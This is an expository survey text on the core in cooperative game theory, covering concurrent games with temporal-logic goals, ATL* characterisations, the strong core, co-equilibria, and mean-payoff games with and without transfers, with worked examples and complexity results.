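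Bargaining theory assumes that either everyone joins the compromise or there is no compromise. But these agents could cooperate with only some of the others, and would have a reason to do so if it gave them a higher payoff. Treutlein therefore asks whether the bargaining solution is in the core, and gives the following example. Each cell lists what an option provides to players 1, 2 and 3, and a player's payoff is the sum of what all three players' options provide to that player.

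| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 3, 0, 0 | 2.5, 2.5, 0 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Player 2 | 0, 3, 0 | 2.5, 2.5, 0 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Player 3 | 0, 0, 3 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

Without a compromise, everyone chooses option 1 and gets 3. The Nash bargaining solution gives the players about 4.33, 4.33 and 5.67. To reach it, players 1 and 2 choose option 3 two thirds of the time and option 2 otherwise, while player 3 always chooses option 1. Player 3 gains the most because the others can help player 3 while giving up little themselves, even though player 3 can do little for them. But if players 1 and 2 always choose option 2, they get at least 5 each whatever player 3 does, so the bargaining solution is outside the alpha-core. The alpha-core does contain (5, 5, 3).

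Under the alpha-core, a deviating coalition expects the worst from outsiders, including threats, which make little sense among agents who cannot observe one another. Treutlein compares it with a core in which the outsiders provide fixed payoffs, such as those from their Nash equilibrium strategies. This second core can be empty, as another example shows. The three players get 5, 5 and 15 when each pursues their own goal. Players 1 and 2 can instead pursue a shared goal, which gives them 8 each but leaves player 3 with 5. Player 3 expects 15 after leaving any agreement, because the others are assumed to return to their separate goals. No feasible outcome gives the three players 8, 8 and 15.

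Under the similar gamma assumption, the game with three firms in one market had a nonempty core because a deviating firm loses when its rivals separate. In the present game, player 3 gains when the other players separate.

Treutlein also considers outsiders who may form any coalitions and make any efficient compromise among themselves, but do not carry out threats. Under this assumption, the core is always nonempty if payoffs are sums of separate contributions, as in both examples. Treutlein proposes using the same assumption to set the disagreement payoffs, by giving each player the most they could get alone against the least favourable of these compromises. However, the Nash bargaining solution may still be unstable. In the first example, the disagreement payoffs remain 3 each, so the solution does not change, and players 1 and 2 can still do better as a pair.

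## Stable strategies when players have goals to win or lose

The players in the prisoner's dilemma act only once, but people who design software agents or robots often need to know how a group of them will behave over an unlimited number of rounds. Each agent may have a goal that it either achieves or doesn't, such as eventually reaching a place or never entering a dangerous area. *Cooperative Concurrent Games* (Gutierrez, Kowara and colleagues, 2023) adapts the core to such games, extending a 2019 paper by Gutierrez, Kraus and Wooldridge. The aim is rational verification, or checking what will happen in a system if its participants choose stable strategies.

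The more traditional approach is to check that one participant succeeds whatever everyone else does. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) uses a self-driving car to show how pessimistic this can be. If all other drivers might conspire to kill the passenger, the safest plan is to leave the car locked in a garage.

### Games that never end

A concurrent game has finitely many states. In each round, all players choose an action at the same time, and their actions and the current state determine the next state. The game starts in a given state and goes on forever, producing an infinite sequence of states called a run.

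A strategy gives a player's action after every possible sequence of states. Some goals require memory. In *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees*, Najib (2026) describes two warehouse robots that carry large pallets together and must keep serving two loading bays. After each delivery they return to the same staging point. If they looked only at their current position, they would make the same choice there every time and, unless something blocked their way, serve at most one bay. They need only remember which bay they served last. Gutierrez and colleagues represent strategies as machines with finitely many memory states, which are enough for the goals they consider.

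These goals are formulas of linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes how the truth of simple statements changes along a run. Let p and q be statements that are true in some states and false in others.

| Formula | When a run satisfies it |
|---|---|
| p | p is true in the first state |
| X p ("next p") | p is true in the second state |
| F p ("eventually p") | p is true in at least one state |
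| G p ("always p") | p is true in every state |
| p U q ("p until q") | q is true in some state, and p is true in every state before it |
| G F p | p is true infinitely often |

We can combine formulas with "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→). For example, G(r → F d) means that whenever there is a request r, there is a delivery d at the same time or later.

Each player i has one goal γᵢ. The player wins on any run that satisfies γᵢ and loses on all others. Players don't care about anything else, such as how soon they win, so a win is in effect worth 1 and a loss 0.

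### Deviations by losing players

A coalition C has a beneficial deviation from a strategy profile s if

- every member of C loses under s, and
- C has a joint strategy with which all its members win, whatever the other players do.

The core defined by these deviations is the alpha-core for payoffs of 0 and 1. Winners cannot do better, so only losers have a reason to deviate.

In an example by Gutierrez and colleagues, player 1 decides in each round whether p is true, and player 2 decides whether q is true. Both have the goal G(p ∧ q), so they win only if both statements are always true. If both players always choose false, they lose, and neither can change this alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The game has infinitely many other equilibria in which both players lose. For instance, they could choose false in round k and true in all other rounds, for any number k.

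None of these equilibria is in the core, because the two players can agree to choose true forever and there are no other players to stop them. Both players win in every core profile. Strong equilibrium also excludes the bad outcomes, but it assumes that players outside a deviating coalition do not respond. Gutierrez and colleagues consider this implausible when those players can cooperate.

Whether a profile is in the core depends only on which players win, because a deviation has to succeed against everything the players outside the deviating group could do, regardless of what they were doing before. Whether a profile is a Nash equilibrium also depends on how the other players would respond in situations that never arise if everyone follows the profile.

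Strategies in this model involve no chance. Suppose player 1 wins by choosing the same action as player 2 in the first round. No single choice guarantees this, so player 1 never has a beneficial deviation. However, player 1 would have an even chance of winning by tossing a coin to choose between two possible actions.

### Why the core is never empty

In a game with win-or-lose goals, we can reach a core profile from any starting profile. If the starting profile is not in the core, some coalition of losers has a beneficial deviation. If its members switch to their new strategies while everyone else continues as before, they win and will keep winning whatever the others do.

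If the new profile is not in the core either, another coalition of losers has a beneficial deviation. None of its members belongs to the first coalition, because everyone in the first coalition is winning. When the second coalition deviates, the first keeps its strategies and still wins, and the second coalition's goals become secure too. Each deviation therefore secures at least one more player's goal. With n players, the process ends after at most n deviations, and it can only end at a core profile.

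Gutierrez and colleagues use the same sequence of deviations but argue that the set of losers shrinks at each step, which is not always true. Suppose player 3 alone chooses between an outcome in which players 1 and 2 win and one in which only player 3 wins. If players 1 and 2 are winning, player 3 deviates, and the number of losers rises from one to two. The theorem still holds because player 3's goal is now secure.

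The proof relies on players having nothing more to gain once their goals are secure. In the game of three players looking for a partner, the alpha-core was empty because the player left alone could always attract someone who was with a second choice. Suppose instead that players win only if they get their preferred partner. No two players prefer each other, so no pair can make both of its members win. Every profile is then in the core, even the one in which all three stay alone, so the guarantee that a core profile exists can be of little use.

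### Coalitions that can guarantee their goals

Gutierrez and colleagues call a coalition fulfilled if its members have a joint strategy that guarantees all their goals. A profile is in the core exactly when every fulfilled coalition has at least one winning member.

A player who already wins can block a deviation that would help someone else. In another of their examples, player 1 chooses up or down in the first round, and the game stays there forever. Player 2 wants up, player 3 wants down, and player 1 wins either way. Players 1 and 3 form a fulfilled coalition, because player 1 can choose down. But up is also in the core, since player 1 gains nothing by switching and player 3 has no influence on the outcome. If side payments were possible, player 3 could offer player 1 a small amount to choose down, and player 2 could make a counteroffer.

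For every fulfilled coalition, however, some core profile makes all its members win. To find one, let the coalition start with the strategy that guarantees its goals, then let other coalitions deviate in turn as in the proof above. No later deviation can affect those goals, because they are already guaranteed.

### Describing the core in ATL*

The alternating-time temporal logic ATL* extends LTL with statements about what coalitions can achieve. The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ψ means that C has a joint strategy that makes ψ true whatever the other players do. Let win(C) be the formula that all members of C achieve their goals, and lose(C) the formula that none of them does. A coalition C is fulfilled exactly when ⟨⟨C⟩⟩win(C) is true.

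Now let φ be any LTL property, such as "the system never stops". Some core profile satisfies φ exactly when the following formula is true:

⋁ ( ⟨⟨N⟩⟩(φ ∧ win(W) ∧ lose(N∖W)) ∧ ⋀ ¬⟨⟨L⟩⟩win(L) ).

Here ⋁ joins the conditions for all sets of winners W with "or", and ⋀ joins the conditions for all non-empty coalitions L of players outside W with "and". For a given W, the formula requires that the players can produce a run on which φ is true and exactly the members of W win, and that no coalition of losers can guarantee its goals.

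To check whether p is ever false in a core profile of the coordination game, we let φ be F ¬p in the formula. The two players have the same goal, so either both win or both lose. If both win, p is always true and φ fails. If both lose, φ may be true, but the players can guarantee their goals together, so the second condition fails. The formula is therefore false, so p is always true in every core profile. We can check whether any other property holds in every core profile in the same way, by asking whether some core profile violates it.

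Najib points out that the formula expresses that a suitable core profile exists, not whether a particular profile is in the core, because profiles cannot be named in ATL*. To test a given profile, one first finds the losers and then checks whether any coalition of them is fulfilled.

The formula also makes it easier to work with simplified models. Two models of a game are bisimilar if their states can be matched so that the same statements are true in matched states and the same actions lead from them to matched states. Bisimilar models satisfy the same ATL* formulas, so someone checking whether a property holds in the core can replace a large model with a smaller bisimilar one. The same replacement can change the answer for Nash equilibria.

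### The time needed to check

A problem is in PSPACE if a computer can solve it with memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the input, even if this takes exponential time. Double exponential time is a much weaker guarantee. It allows about 2^(2^k) steps, where k can grow polynomially with that length. This is about 4 billion steps for k = 5 and 18 quintillion for k = 6. Gutierrez and colleagues prove the following results for games with at least two players.

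| Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Is a given joint strategy a beneficial deviation? | PSPACE |
| Can a given coalition guarantee its goals? | Double exponential time |
| Is a given profile in the core? | Double exponential time |
| Does a property hold in some core profile, or in all of them? | Double exponential time |

Each problem is among the hardest in its class, so these bounds are essentially the best possible. With one player, all of the problems are in PSPACE.

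Checking a given deviation is easier because the coalition's strategies are known. We can build them into the rules of the game, so that only the outsiders have choices, and then search for a run on which some member of the coalition loses. For the other questions, we have to find a strategy that succeeds against every response, or prove that none exists. The number of coalitions is less of a problem, since ten players can form only 1,023 of them, whereas testing a single one may take double exponential time.

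Using the core instead of Nash equilibrium doesn't make rational verification harder in this sense, since checking whether a property holds in some Nash equilibrium also takes double exponential time. Existing verification tools such as MCMAS can check ATL* formulas.

### Punishments that spare the winners

Under the definition so far, outsiders may punish a deviation even if this turns winners among them into losers. Gutierrez and colleagues therefore also define a strong core, which counts a punishment only if everyone who was winning before the deviation still wins. A coalition of losers has a strong beneficial deviation if

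- all its members win when the outsiders keep their strategies, and
- they also win under every response by the outsiders that leaves all the original winners winning.

The strong core is the set of profiles that have no strong beneficial deviation. Every ordinary beneficial deviation is also a strong one, so the strong core is a subset of the core.

They illustrate the difference with a game in which only the first round matters.

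| | Player 2 chooses a | Player 2 chooses b |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses a | Player 1 wins | Player 2 wins |
| Player 1 chooses b | Nobody wins | Nobody wins |

At (a, a), player 2 could switch to b and win. Player 1 could respond with b, so the switch does not guarantee player 2 a win, and (a, a) is in the core. But player 1 can no longer win once player 2 chooses b, so player 1 has no response that the strong core permits, and (a, a) is not in the strong core.

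Gutierrez and colleagues regard the punishment as irrational for player 1. This is debatable, because player 1 loses anyway after player 2 switches, so the punishment does not make player 1 worse off. In this game, the strong core excludes an outcome with a winner but keeps both outcomes in which nobody wins. At (b, a), for example, player 1 could win by switching to a, but player 2 could then respond with b. The definition permits this response because (b, a) has no winners to protect.

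With two players, the strong core is never empty. Suppose it were empty in some game. Then no profile makes both players win, because such a profile would be stable. If only player 1 wins at some profile, player 2 has a strong beneficial deviation to a profile where only player 2 wins. Player 1 then has a strong beneficial deviation from the new profile to one where only player 1 wins. But player 1 could respond to player 2's deviation with this same strategy and make player 2 lose, so player 2's deviation was not strong. The same argument rules out profiles where only player 2 wins. So nobody wins at any profile, which makes every profile stable and contradicts the assumption that the strong core is empty.

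A longer case analysis extends the result to three players, but with four players the strong core can be empty. In the counterexample, each player chooses 0 or 1 in the first round, and these choices determine which two players win. In the table, 0110 means that players 2 and 3 choose 1 and the other two choose 0.

| Winners | Choices that lead to this result | Strong beneficial deviation |
|---|---|---|
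| 1 and 2 | 0000, 0001, 0100, 1100 | Player 3 chooses 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 0010, 0011, 0110 | Players 2 and 4 choose 1 |
| 1 and 4 | 0101, 1101, 1111 | Player 2 chooses 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 1001, 1010, 1011, 1110 | Player 1 chooses 0 |
| 2 and 4 | 0111 | Player 1 chooses 1 |
| 3 and 4 | 1000 | Player 1 chooses 0 |

Exactly two players win each time, so a permitted response would have to make the original pair win again. Suppose players 1 and 2 are winning and player 3 switches from 0 to 1. Player 3 then wins with either player 1 or player 2. Player 3 chooses 0 throughout the first row, so the others cannot restore the original result. The other rows work the same way. Gutierrez and colleagues found this game through a computer search of all games up to a certain size, and they call it counter-intuitive.

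They also had to use a more expressive language, strategy logic, to describe the strong core, and they believe ATL* cannot describe it. Their method for checking whether a property holds in the strong core takes triple exponential time, but they don't prove that this much time is necessary.

### One plan for several coalitions

A player who controls p can guarantee that p is always true, and can also guarantee that it is always false. In ATL*, both statements are true together, because each can refer to a different strategy. Enqvist and Goranko (2022), in *The temporal logic of coalitional goal assignments in concurrent multi-player games*, introduce an operator that requires the same strategies to serve several goals. They write a list of coalitions and their goals as C₁ ▷ θ₁; C₂ ▷ θ₂; and so on. The formula

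⟨[C₁ ▷ θ₁; C₂ ▷ θ₂; …]⟩

is true if there is a single strategy profile in which, for every coalition on the list, the strategies of its members guarantee its goal whatever everyone else does.

In one of their examples, Alice and Bob each own a server with a password. They want to exchange passwords but don't trust each other. Let a mean that Alice has access to Bob's data, and b that Bob has access to Alice's. A safe exchange is possible if the following formula is true:

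⟨[{Alice, Bob} ▷ F(a ∧ b); {Alice} ▷ G(b → a); {Bob} ▷ G(a → b)]⟩.

The first goal ensures that the exchange takes place if both follow the plan. The other two goals protect each person if the other doesn't follow it. As long as Alice follows her part of the plan, Bob can access her data only when she can access his.

Whether such a plan exists depends on what Alice and Bob can do. If they can only send passwords directly, neither can safely send first. Sending them at the same time isn't safe either, because one of them might not send theirs. They could exchange passwords safely if a device collected both and then released them together.

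The order of moves matters in another of their examples, which is based on a well-known puzzle. Three sheep and three wolves have to cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the wolves will eat any sheep they outnumber. The animals can all cross safely if they all follow a plan, but the sheep also want to be safe if the wolves don't follow it. No plan ensures this when all the animals move simultaneously. If, for instance, the plan is for a sheep and a wolf to cross first but the wolf stays behind, two sheep are left with three wolves. A safe plan exists if the sheep can see the wolves' choices before making their own.

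Players may also need to remember who did what. Suppose player 1 shares one goal with player 2 and another with player 3. If one of them abandons the plan, player 1 should protect the goal shared with the other. When both deviations lead to the same state, player 1 can only tell who deviated by remembering the actions, so Enqvist and Goranko let strategies depend on past actions as well as past states.

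### Nash equilibrium and co-equilibrium

The new operator can express that a Nash equilibrium exists, which ATL* cannot do. Suppose that players 1 and 2 have the goals X α and X β, which concern only the next state. A Nash equilibrium in which only player 1 wins exists exactly when

⟨[{1, 2} ▷ X(α ∧ ¬β); {1} ▷ X ¬β]⟩

is true. The second goal requires that player 1's strategy prevent β whatever player 2 does, so player 2 cannot gain by deviating. Similar formulas cover the other possible sets of winners.

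Enqvist and Goranko nevertheless argue that Nash equilibrium makes little sense for win-or-lose goals. When payoffs are numerical, players may follow a profile because others could lower their payoffs if they deviated. But losers already have the worst possible result, so this threat cannot deter them.

The same objection applies to the core. In the two-player game above, (a, b) is both a Nash equilibrium and a core profile. Player 1 loses in this profile and might as well choose b, which would make player 2 lose too. Under both concepts, losers cannot gain by deviating, but they have no reason to cooperate either.

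As an alternative, Enqvist and Goranko propose the co-equilibrium. This is a strategy profile that achieves a common goal if everyone follows it, and also guarantees each player's own goal as long as that player follows it, even if all the others deviate. For a common goal θ, a co-equilibrium exists exactly when

⟨[N ▷ θ; {1} ▷ γ₁; …; {n} ▷ γₙ]⟩

is true. The formula for the password exchange has this form.

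Everyone wins in a co-equilibrium, so it is always in the core. But one exists only if each player can guarantee their own goal without help. The coordination game has no co-equilibrium, because neither player alone can keep both p and q true. Co-equilibrium therefore seems best suited to situations like Alice and Bob's, where the individual goals concern what must not happen and the common goal contains the benefits of cooperation.

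Enqvist and Goranko can also express membership of the core. A strategy profile s is in the core exactly when

⋀ ¬⟨[C ▷ win(C)]⟩

is true, where ⋀ joins the conditions for all coalitions C whose members lose under s. With only one coalition on the list, the operator means the same as ⟨⟨C⟩⟩, so the new logic offers no advantage over ATL* for describing the core. It also doesn't directly cover nested goals such as G F p.

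The worst-case bound on checking time is double exponential in the length of the formula, but for a fixed formula the time grows only polynomially with the size of the game. Checking may therefore be practical for large systems if there are few players and their goals are short.

### Chance and unreliable messages

Other researchers have added chance to these games. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives each player a probabilistic temporal goal on finite runs and studies how the players can learn their strategies.

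*Concurrent Stochastic Lossy Channel Games* (Stan, Najib and colleagues, 2023) considers players who communicate through a queue of messages. In every round, each message disappears with a fixed probability. The queue can grow without limit, so the game has infinitely many states. Players may choose their actions at random, and a player wins if their goal holds with probability 1. The core is still never empty, because the same argument about secure goals applies.

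In one example, a sender wants to keep a queue below a certain length and a receiver wants to get a correct message. An attacker can scramble a message by guessing its type. The sender and receiver can achieve both goals by cooperating and choosing messages at random, so they never both lose in a core profile. In a Nash equilibrium, however, the queue may become too long or the correct message may never arrive.

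No algorithm can determine, for every such game with LTL goals, whether some core profile has a given property. This is true even with one player, who may want one condition to hold infinitely often and another to hold permanently from some point on. Stan and colleagues provide an algorithm for simpler goals, such as reaching a certain set of states, or always staying in it, with probability 1. Like the ATL* formula, the algorithm goes through each possible set of winners and checks whether any coalition of losers could guarantee its goals.

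## Long-run average payoffs, with and without transfers

A goal that a player either achieves or misses cannot express that a warehouse robot would rather make ten deliveries an hour than five. Mean-payoff games replace such goals with numbers. They are concurrent games in which each state s pays every player i an amount wᵢ(s), and players care only about their average payment in the long run. If a run passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, player i's payoff is

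lim inf (1/n)(wᵢ(s₀) + wᵢ(s₁) + … + wᵢ(sₙ₋₁)) as n → ∞.

The lim inf is the lowest level to which the averages keep returning, so a run has a payoff even if its averages never converge. When strategies have finite memory, the run eventually repeats one cycle forever, and the payoff is the average over that cycle. Rewards in the first million rounds do not affect the long-run average, so the model suits only very patient players.

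As before, a coalition has a beneficial deviation if it can give every member a higher payoff, whatever the other players do.

### A cycle of deviations

The core is never empty with win-or-lose goals, but Gutierrez and colleagues show in *Cooperative Concurrent Games* that it can be empty when payoffs are averages. In their example, three players start in a state P and each choose H or T.

| Choices of players 1, 2 and 3 | Next state | Payments to players 1, 2 and 3 |
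|---|---|---|
| HHH or HHT | R | 2, 1, 0 |
| HTH or TTH | B | 0, 2, 1 |
| THT or TTT | Y | 1, 0, 2 |
| HTT or THH | P | −1, −1, −1 |

The players choose again whenever they are in P, but R, B and Y are permanent. The final state therefore determines everyone's payoff.

Each pair can force one of the permanent states. Players 1 and 2 reach R if both choose H, whatever player 3 does. Players 2 and 3 reach B if player 2 chooses T and player 3 chooses H, and players 1 and 3 reach Y if both choose T.

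If the players plan to stay in P forever, all three would gain by going anywhere else. If they plan to go to R, players 2 and 3 can force B instead, which raises their payoffs from 1 and 0 to 2 and 1. If they plan to go to B, players 1 and 3 can deviate to Y, which raises their payoffs from 0 and 1 to 1 and 2. If they plan to go to Y, players 1 and 2 can deviate to R, which raises their payoffs from 1 and 0 to 2 and 1. Every profile leads to one of these four results, so the core is empty. Each deviation is a different choice at the start. The players don't move around this cycle, since nobody can leave R after reaching it.

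The existence proof for win-or-lose goals fails here because player 2, who can secure a payoff of 1 with player 1, would give that up to get 2 with player 3.

### Why two players always have a core

Gutierrez and colleagues also prove that the core is never empty with one or two players. With two players, let a₁ and a₂ be the highest payoffs each can guarantee alone. If both use the strategies that guarantee these payoffs, player 1 gets at least a₁ and player 2 gets at least a₂. Of all the outcomes that meet both conditions, take one with the largest total. Neither player can guarantee more alone, and the two cannot both gain together because their total would then be larger. With three players, an outcome also has to satisfy each pair, and there may be no outcome that satisfies them all.

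The argument assumes that a largest total exists. This is true if strategies can use unlimited memory, but it can fail with finite memory.

### The same numbers with transfers

Gutierrez and colleagues do not consider side payments, but suppose players could pay one another in every round. A coalition's worth would then be the largest long-run total it can guarantee, its alpha worth computed from averages. In the three-player game, each pair is worth 2 + 1 = 3, and all three players together are also worth 3. Satisfying every pair would take a total of at least 4.5, so the core is empty with transfers too. Conitzer and Sandholm use the same payoffs for the three pairs in a game without rounds, and also find the core empty with and without transfers.

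Small changes to the game can make the results with and without transfers differ. Suppose first that P gives each player 1 instead of −1. Staying there forever is now stable without transfers, because each of the other states gives only one player more than 1, and no player can force a state alone. With transfers, players 1 and 2 can instead go to R, split their total of 3 equally and get 1.5 each. Each pair still has a worth of 3, and so does the whole group, so no division is stable.

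Suppose that P pays −1 again, but the players also have an option that leads to permanent payments of (5, 0, 0) if all three choose it. If fewer than three choose it, it has the same effect as H, so each pair can still force the same state as before. Without transfers, the new outcome is not stable, because players 2 and 3 can force B, where they get 2 and 1 instead of nothing. The other outcomes are unstable for the same reasons as before, so the core remains empty. With transfers, the whole group can earn 5, and an equal split gives each pair 10/3, which is more than the 3 it could earn alone.

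| Game | Core without transfers | Core with transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Empty | Empty |
| P pays (1, 1, 1) | Contains only (1, 1, 1) | Empty |
| (5, 0, 0) added to the original | Empty | Gives each player between 1 and 2, with a total of 5 |

Transfers let coalitions object to more outcomes and let the whole group offer more, so allowing them can either create a core or destroy one. Conitzer and Sandholm study a rule under which only the grand coalition can make transfers, which isolates the effect on what the whole group can offer. In the original game, all three players could then go to R and player 1 could pay 1 to player 3, giving everyone 1. No pair could improve on this, because the member with the lower payoff would get exactly 1 after deviating, and the other could not pay them to join.

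### Taking turns

Players who cannot pay one another can sometimes share gains by taking turns. Gutierrez, Lin and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Characterising and Verifying the Core in Concurrent Multi-Player Mean-Payoff Games*. Two players start in a middle state that pays nothing. If both choose L, they move to a state that pays one unit to player 1, and if both choose R, they move to one that pays one unit to player 2. If they choose differently, they stay in the middle. After each payment they return to the middle.

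If player 1 always chooses L and player 2 always chooses R, both get 0 in every round. This is a Nash equilibrium, but it is not in the core, because the players can both do better by alternating between the two states that give a payoff. Each then receives one unit every four rounds, an average of ¼ per round. To do this, they have to remember which of the two states they visited last, as in the example of the warehouse robots with two loading bays.

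The core includes a profile that needs no memory and never visits the state that pays player 2. In this profile, both players always choose L. Player 1 averages ½, the highest payoff possible in this game, so no deviation can benefit both players. Player 2 gets 0 but can't secure anything better alone. The core also contains every other profile with a total payoff of ½, however unequal the shares. Gutierrez, Lin and colleagues conclude that every core profile visits both paying states infinitely often, and Najib, in *Verification of Cooperative and Concurrent Multi-Player Mean-Payoff Games*, adds that every core profile requires memory, but their definition of the core does not support either claim.

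Taking turns can also make the core of the three-player game nonempty. Suppose that R, B and Y each last nine rounds and then lead back to P. The players could rotate through the three states, which would give everyone an average of 0.8 after the losses in P. If players 1 and 2 forced R every time, player 1 would get 1.7, but player 2 would still get only 0.8. No other plan would give player 2 more, because player 3 can always choose T, which keeps the game out of B, the only state that pays player 2 more than 1. Similar responses stop the other pairs from doing better, so the rotation is in the core.

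### When finite memory is not enough

*The Complexity of Multi-Mean-Payoff and Multi-Energy Games* (Velner, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2012) studies players who want high averages on several measures at once. In one example, a single player can stay in one state to earn 2 on the first measure, or in another state to earn 2 on the second, but moving between them earns nothing. If the player spends n rounds in each state in turn and keeps increasing n, moves become rarer and both averages approach 1. A finite-memory strategy eventually repeats a cycle in which moves take up a fixed share of the time, so it falls short of 1 on at least one measure.

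This can leave a two-player game with an empty core if strategies must have finite memory. Suppose the two measures are the payoffs of two players who must agree on each move, and either player can end the arrangement, which gives both of them ½ forever. Staying in one state forever gives one player nothing, so that player would end the arrangement. If the players keep alternating between states, both would gain by lengthening their stays in the same proportion. If they take ½ each, they could get ⅔ each by alternating with stays of two rounds. Every finite-memory profile therefore has a beneficial deviation. With unlimited memory, each player can get exactly 1, and this outcome is in the core.

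The difference may matter little in practice, since the players can get as close to 1 as they like with a finite-memory strategy. They would then gain very little by deviating, so even a small cost of reorganising would make the arrangement stable.

### What a coalition can enforce

To test for a core without searching through strategies, Gutierrez, Lin and colleagues look at the payoffs that each coalition can enforce. A list of payoffs is enforceable for C if C has a joint strategy that gives every member at least the listed amount, whatever the outsiders do. In the original three-player game, the enforceable lists for players 2 and 3 are exactly those with

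x₂ ≤ 2 and x₃ ≤ 1.

A coalition has a beneficial deviation exactly when it can enforce a list that gives every member strictly more than their current payoff.

Outsiders can limit a coalition C's payoffs just as well without memory, so we need to consider only their finitely many memoryless strategies. Against any fixed one, C alone controls the path through the game. It can eventually stay within a set of states between which it can move freely, and divide its time there among different cycles. Its possible payoffs are then weighted averages of those cycles' payoffs, together with all lower payoffs. C can enforce the lists of payoffs that it can achieve against every memoryless strategy of the outsiders. These lists form a finite union of polyhedra (regions with flat sides). *The Adversarial Stackelberg Value in Quantitative Games* (2020) describes an exponential-time algorithm that computes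 such a set.

### The half-space condition

Each flat side of a polyhedron comes from an inequality Σ aᵢxᵢ ≤ b, which describes a half-space, the set of all points on one side of a flat boundary. A payoff vector is safe from the deviations in a polyhedron if it does not lie strictly inside, which means at least one of the inequalities holds in reverse, as Σ aᵢxᵢ ≥ b. Najib calls the reversed half-spaces "blocking".

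The theorem of Gutierrez, Lin and colleagues states that the core is nonempty exactly when we can choose one inequality from every polyhedron of every coalition and find a payoff vector that

- satisfies all the chosen inequalities in reverse, and
- lies in the set that the grand coalition can enforce.

They assume that strategies have finite memory, but the previous example shows that attaining the payoff vector may require unlimited memory. For the theorem to hold exactly, therefore, players must be able to use unlimited memory.

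For the three-player game, the pairs give the following conditions:

- x₁ ≥ 2 or x₂ ≥ 1, for players 1 and 2
- x₂ ≥ 2 or x₃ ≥ 1, for players 2 and 3
- x₃ ≥ 2 or x₁ ≥ 1, for players 1 and 3

Each of the eight ways to choose one inequality from each line requires the payoffs to meet at least one of four conditions: player 1 gets at least 2 and player 3 at least 1; player 2 gets at least 2 and player 1 at least 1; player 3 gets at least 2 and player 2 at least 1; or all three players get at least 1. None of the vectors (2, 1, 0), (0, 2, 1) and (1, 0, 2) meets any of these conditions, so the core is empty. If the payoffs at P are instead (1, 1, 1), staying there meets the last condition.

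### Comparison with balancedness

With transfers, the payoffs that a coalition C can enforce satisfy a single inequality, x(C) ≤ v(C). Reversing it gives the usual core condition, x(C) ≥ v(C), so one linear programme decides whether the core is empty, and its dual gives the test for balancedness. Without transfers, the inequalities must be chosen, and each choice leads to a separate linear programme. The number of choices can be enormous.

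Scarf's version of balancedness avoids these choices, but it is only a sufficient condition for a nonempty core. In the three-player game, every pair can give its members their payoffs in a vector x only if x gives no player more than 1. Balancedness therefore requires the whole group to be able to achieve (1, 1, 1). The original game fails this requirement, while the version in which P gives each player 1 meets every balancedness requirement.

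But suppose we add an outcome (2, 0, 1) to the original game, available only if all three players choose it. The game is still not balanced, because (1, 1, 1) still can't be achieved, but the new outcome is in the core. Player 1 already gets 2 and would not gain by joining player 2 or player 3, and player 3 already gets the 1 that player 2 could offer. We can confirm this with the half-space condition, since player 1 gets at least 2 and player 3 at least 1.

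*On Scarf's Theorem for Generalized Cooperative Games* (Bludov and Musin, 2025) describes a weaker solution, the fractional core, which is never empty in ordinary games without transfers. It contains the payoff vectors that leave no coalition with a beneficial deviation and that every coalition in some balanced collection could provide for its members. The whole group need not be able to achieve them. In the original three-player game, (1, 1, 1) is such a vector. It is also the average of the payments in R, B and Y, so the players could achieve it if they could divide their time equally among those states. Gutierrez, Lin and colleagues conjecture that quasi-concave payoffs, which Scarf used to prove that the alpha-core is nonempty, are also important in mean-payoff games.

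### Core outcomes that waste something

An outcome is Pareto optimal if no other outcome gives one player more without giving another less. With transfers, every core outcome of a superadditive game is Pareto optimal. Gutierrez, Lin and colleagues show that core outcomes of mean-payoff games without transfers may not be. In their example, player 1 receives the same payoff whatever happens. Player 2 gets 1 if both players choose L, more if both choose R, and −1 if only player 2 chooses R. The outcome where both choose L is in the core, because player 2 cannot gain by switching alone and player 1 cannot gain at all.

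The waste arises because every member of a deviating coalition must gain and player 2 cannot pay player 1 to choose R. Allowing deviations that benefit some members and harm none would rule out this outcome, but the resulting stricter core would be empty more often. For instance, in the three-player game where P yields (1, 1, 1), players 1 and 2 could go to R, which raises player 1's payoff to 2 and leaves player 2's at 1.

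### The cost of checking these games

Deciding whether a coalition can enforce a given list of payoffs is coNP-complete. Deciding whether a mean-payoff game has a non-empty core is harder. It requires determining whether there is a payoff vector such that, for every coalition and every list of higher payoffs, there is a strategy for the outsiders that stops the coalition from enforcing that list. Problems with three alternating layers of this kind ("there is", "for every", "there is") form the class Σ₃ᵖ, and Gutierrez, Lin and colleagues prove that this one is among the hardest in the class. Deciding whether these games have a Nash equilibrium is only NP-complete.

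The proof relies on the polyhedra. If the half-space condition holds, some payoff vector that satisfies it has a short description. An algorithm can guess that vector rather than a strategy, which can be arbitrarily large.

| Question | Memoryless strategies | Finite-memory strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Does some coalition have a beneficial deviation from a given profile? | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
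| Is a given profile in the core? | coNP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Is the core nonempty? | In Σ₂ᵖ, which has two layers | Σ₃ᵖ-complete |

With finite memory, testing whether a given profile is in the core appears to be harder than deciding whether any core profile exists, because testing requires working out the profile's payoffs. Suppose ten players repeat their actions every 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19, 23 and 29 rounds respectively. Each strategy is short, but their combined pattern repeats only after about 6.5 billion rounds. A computer can follow this pattern with little memory, but it may need a very long time.

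Checking whether some or all core profiles satisfy an LTL property is PSPACE-complete. This is much easier than when the players have LTL goals, where the same question takes double exponential time. For simpler properties, such as "if requests keep arriving, deliveries keep happening", deciding whether some core profile has the property is Σ₃ᵖ-complete, so its complexity is no higher than that of deciding whether the core is nonempty.
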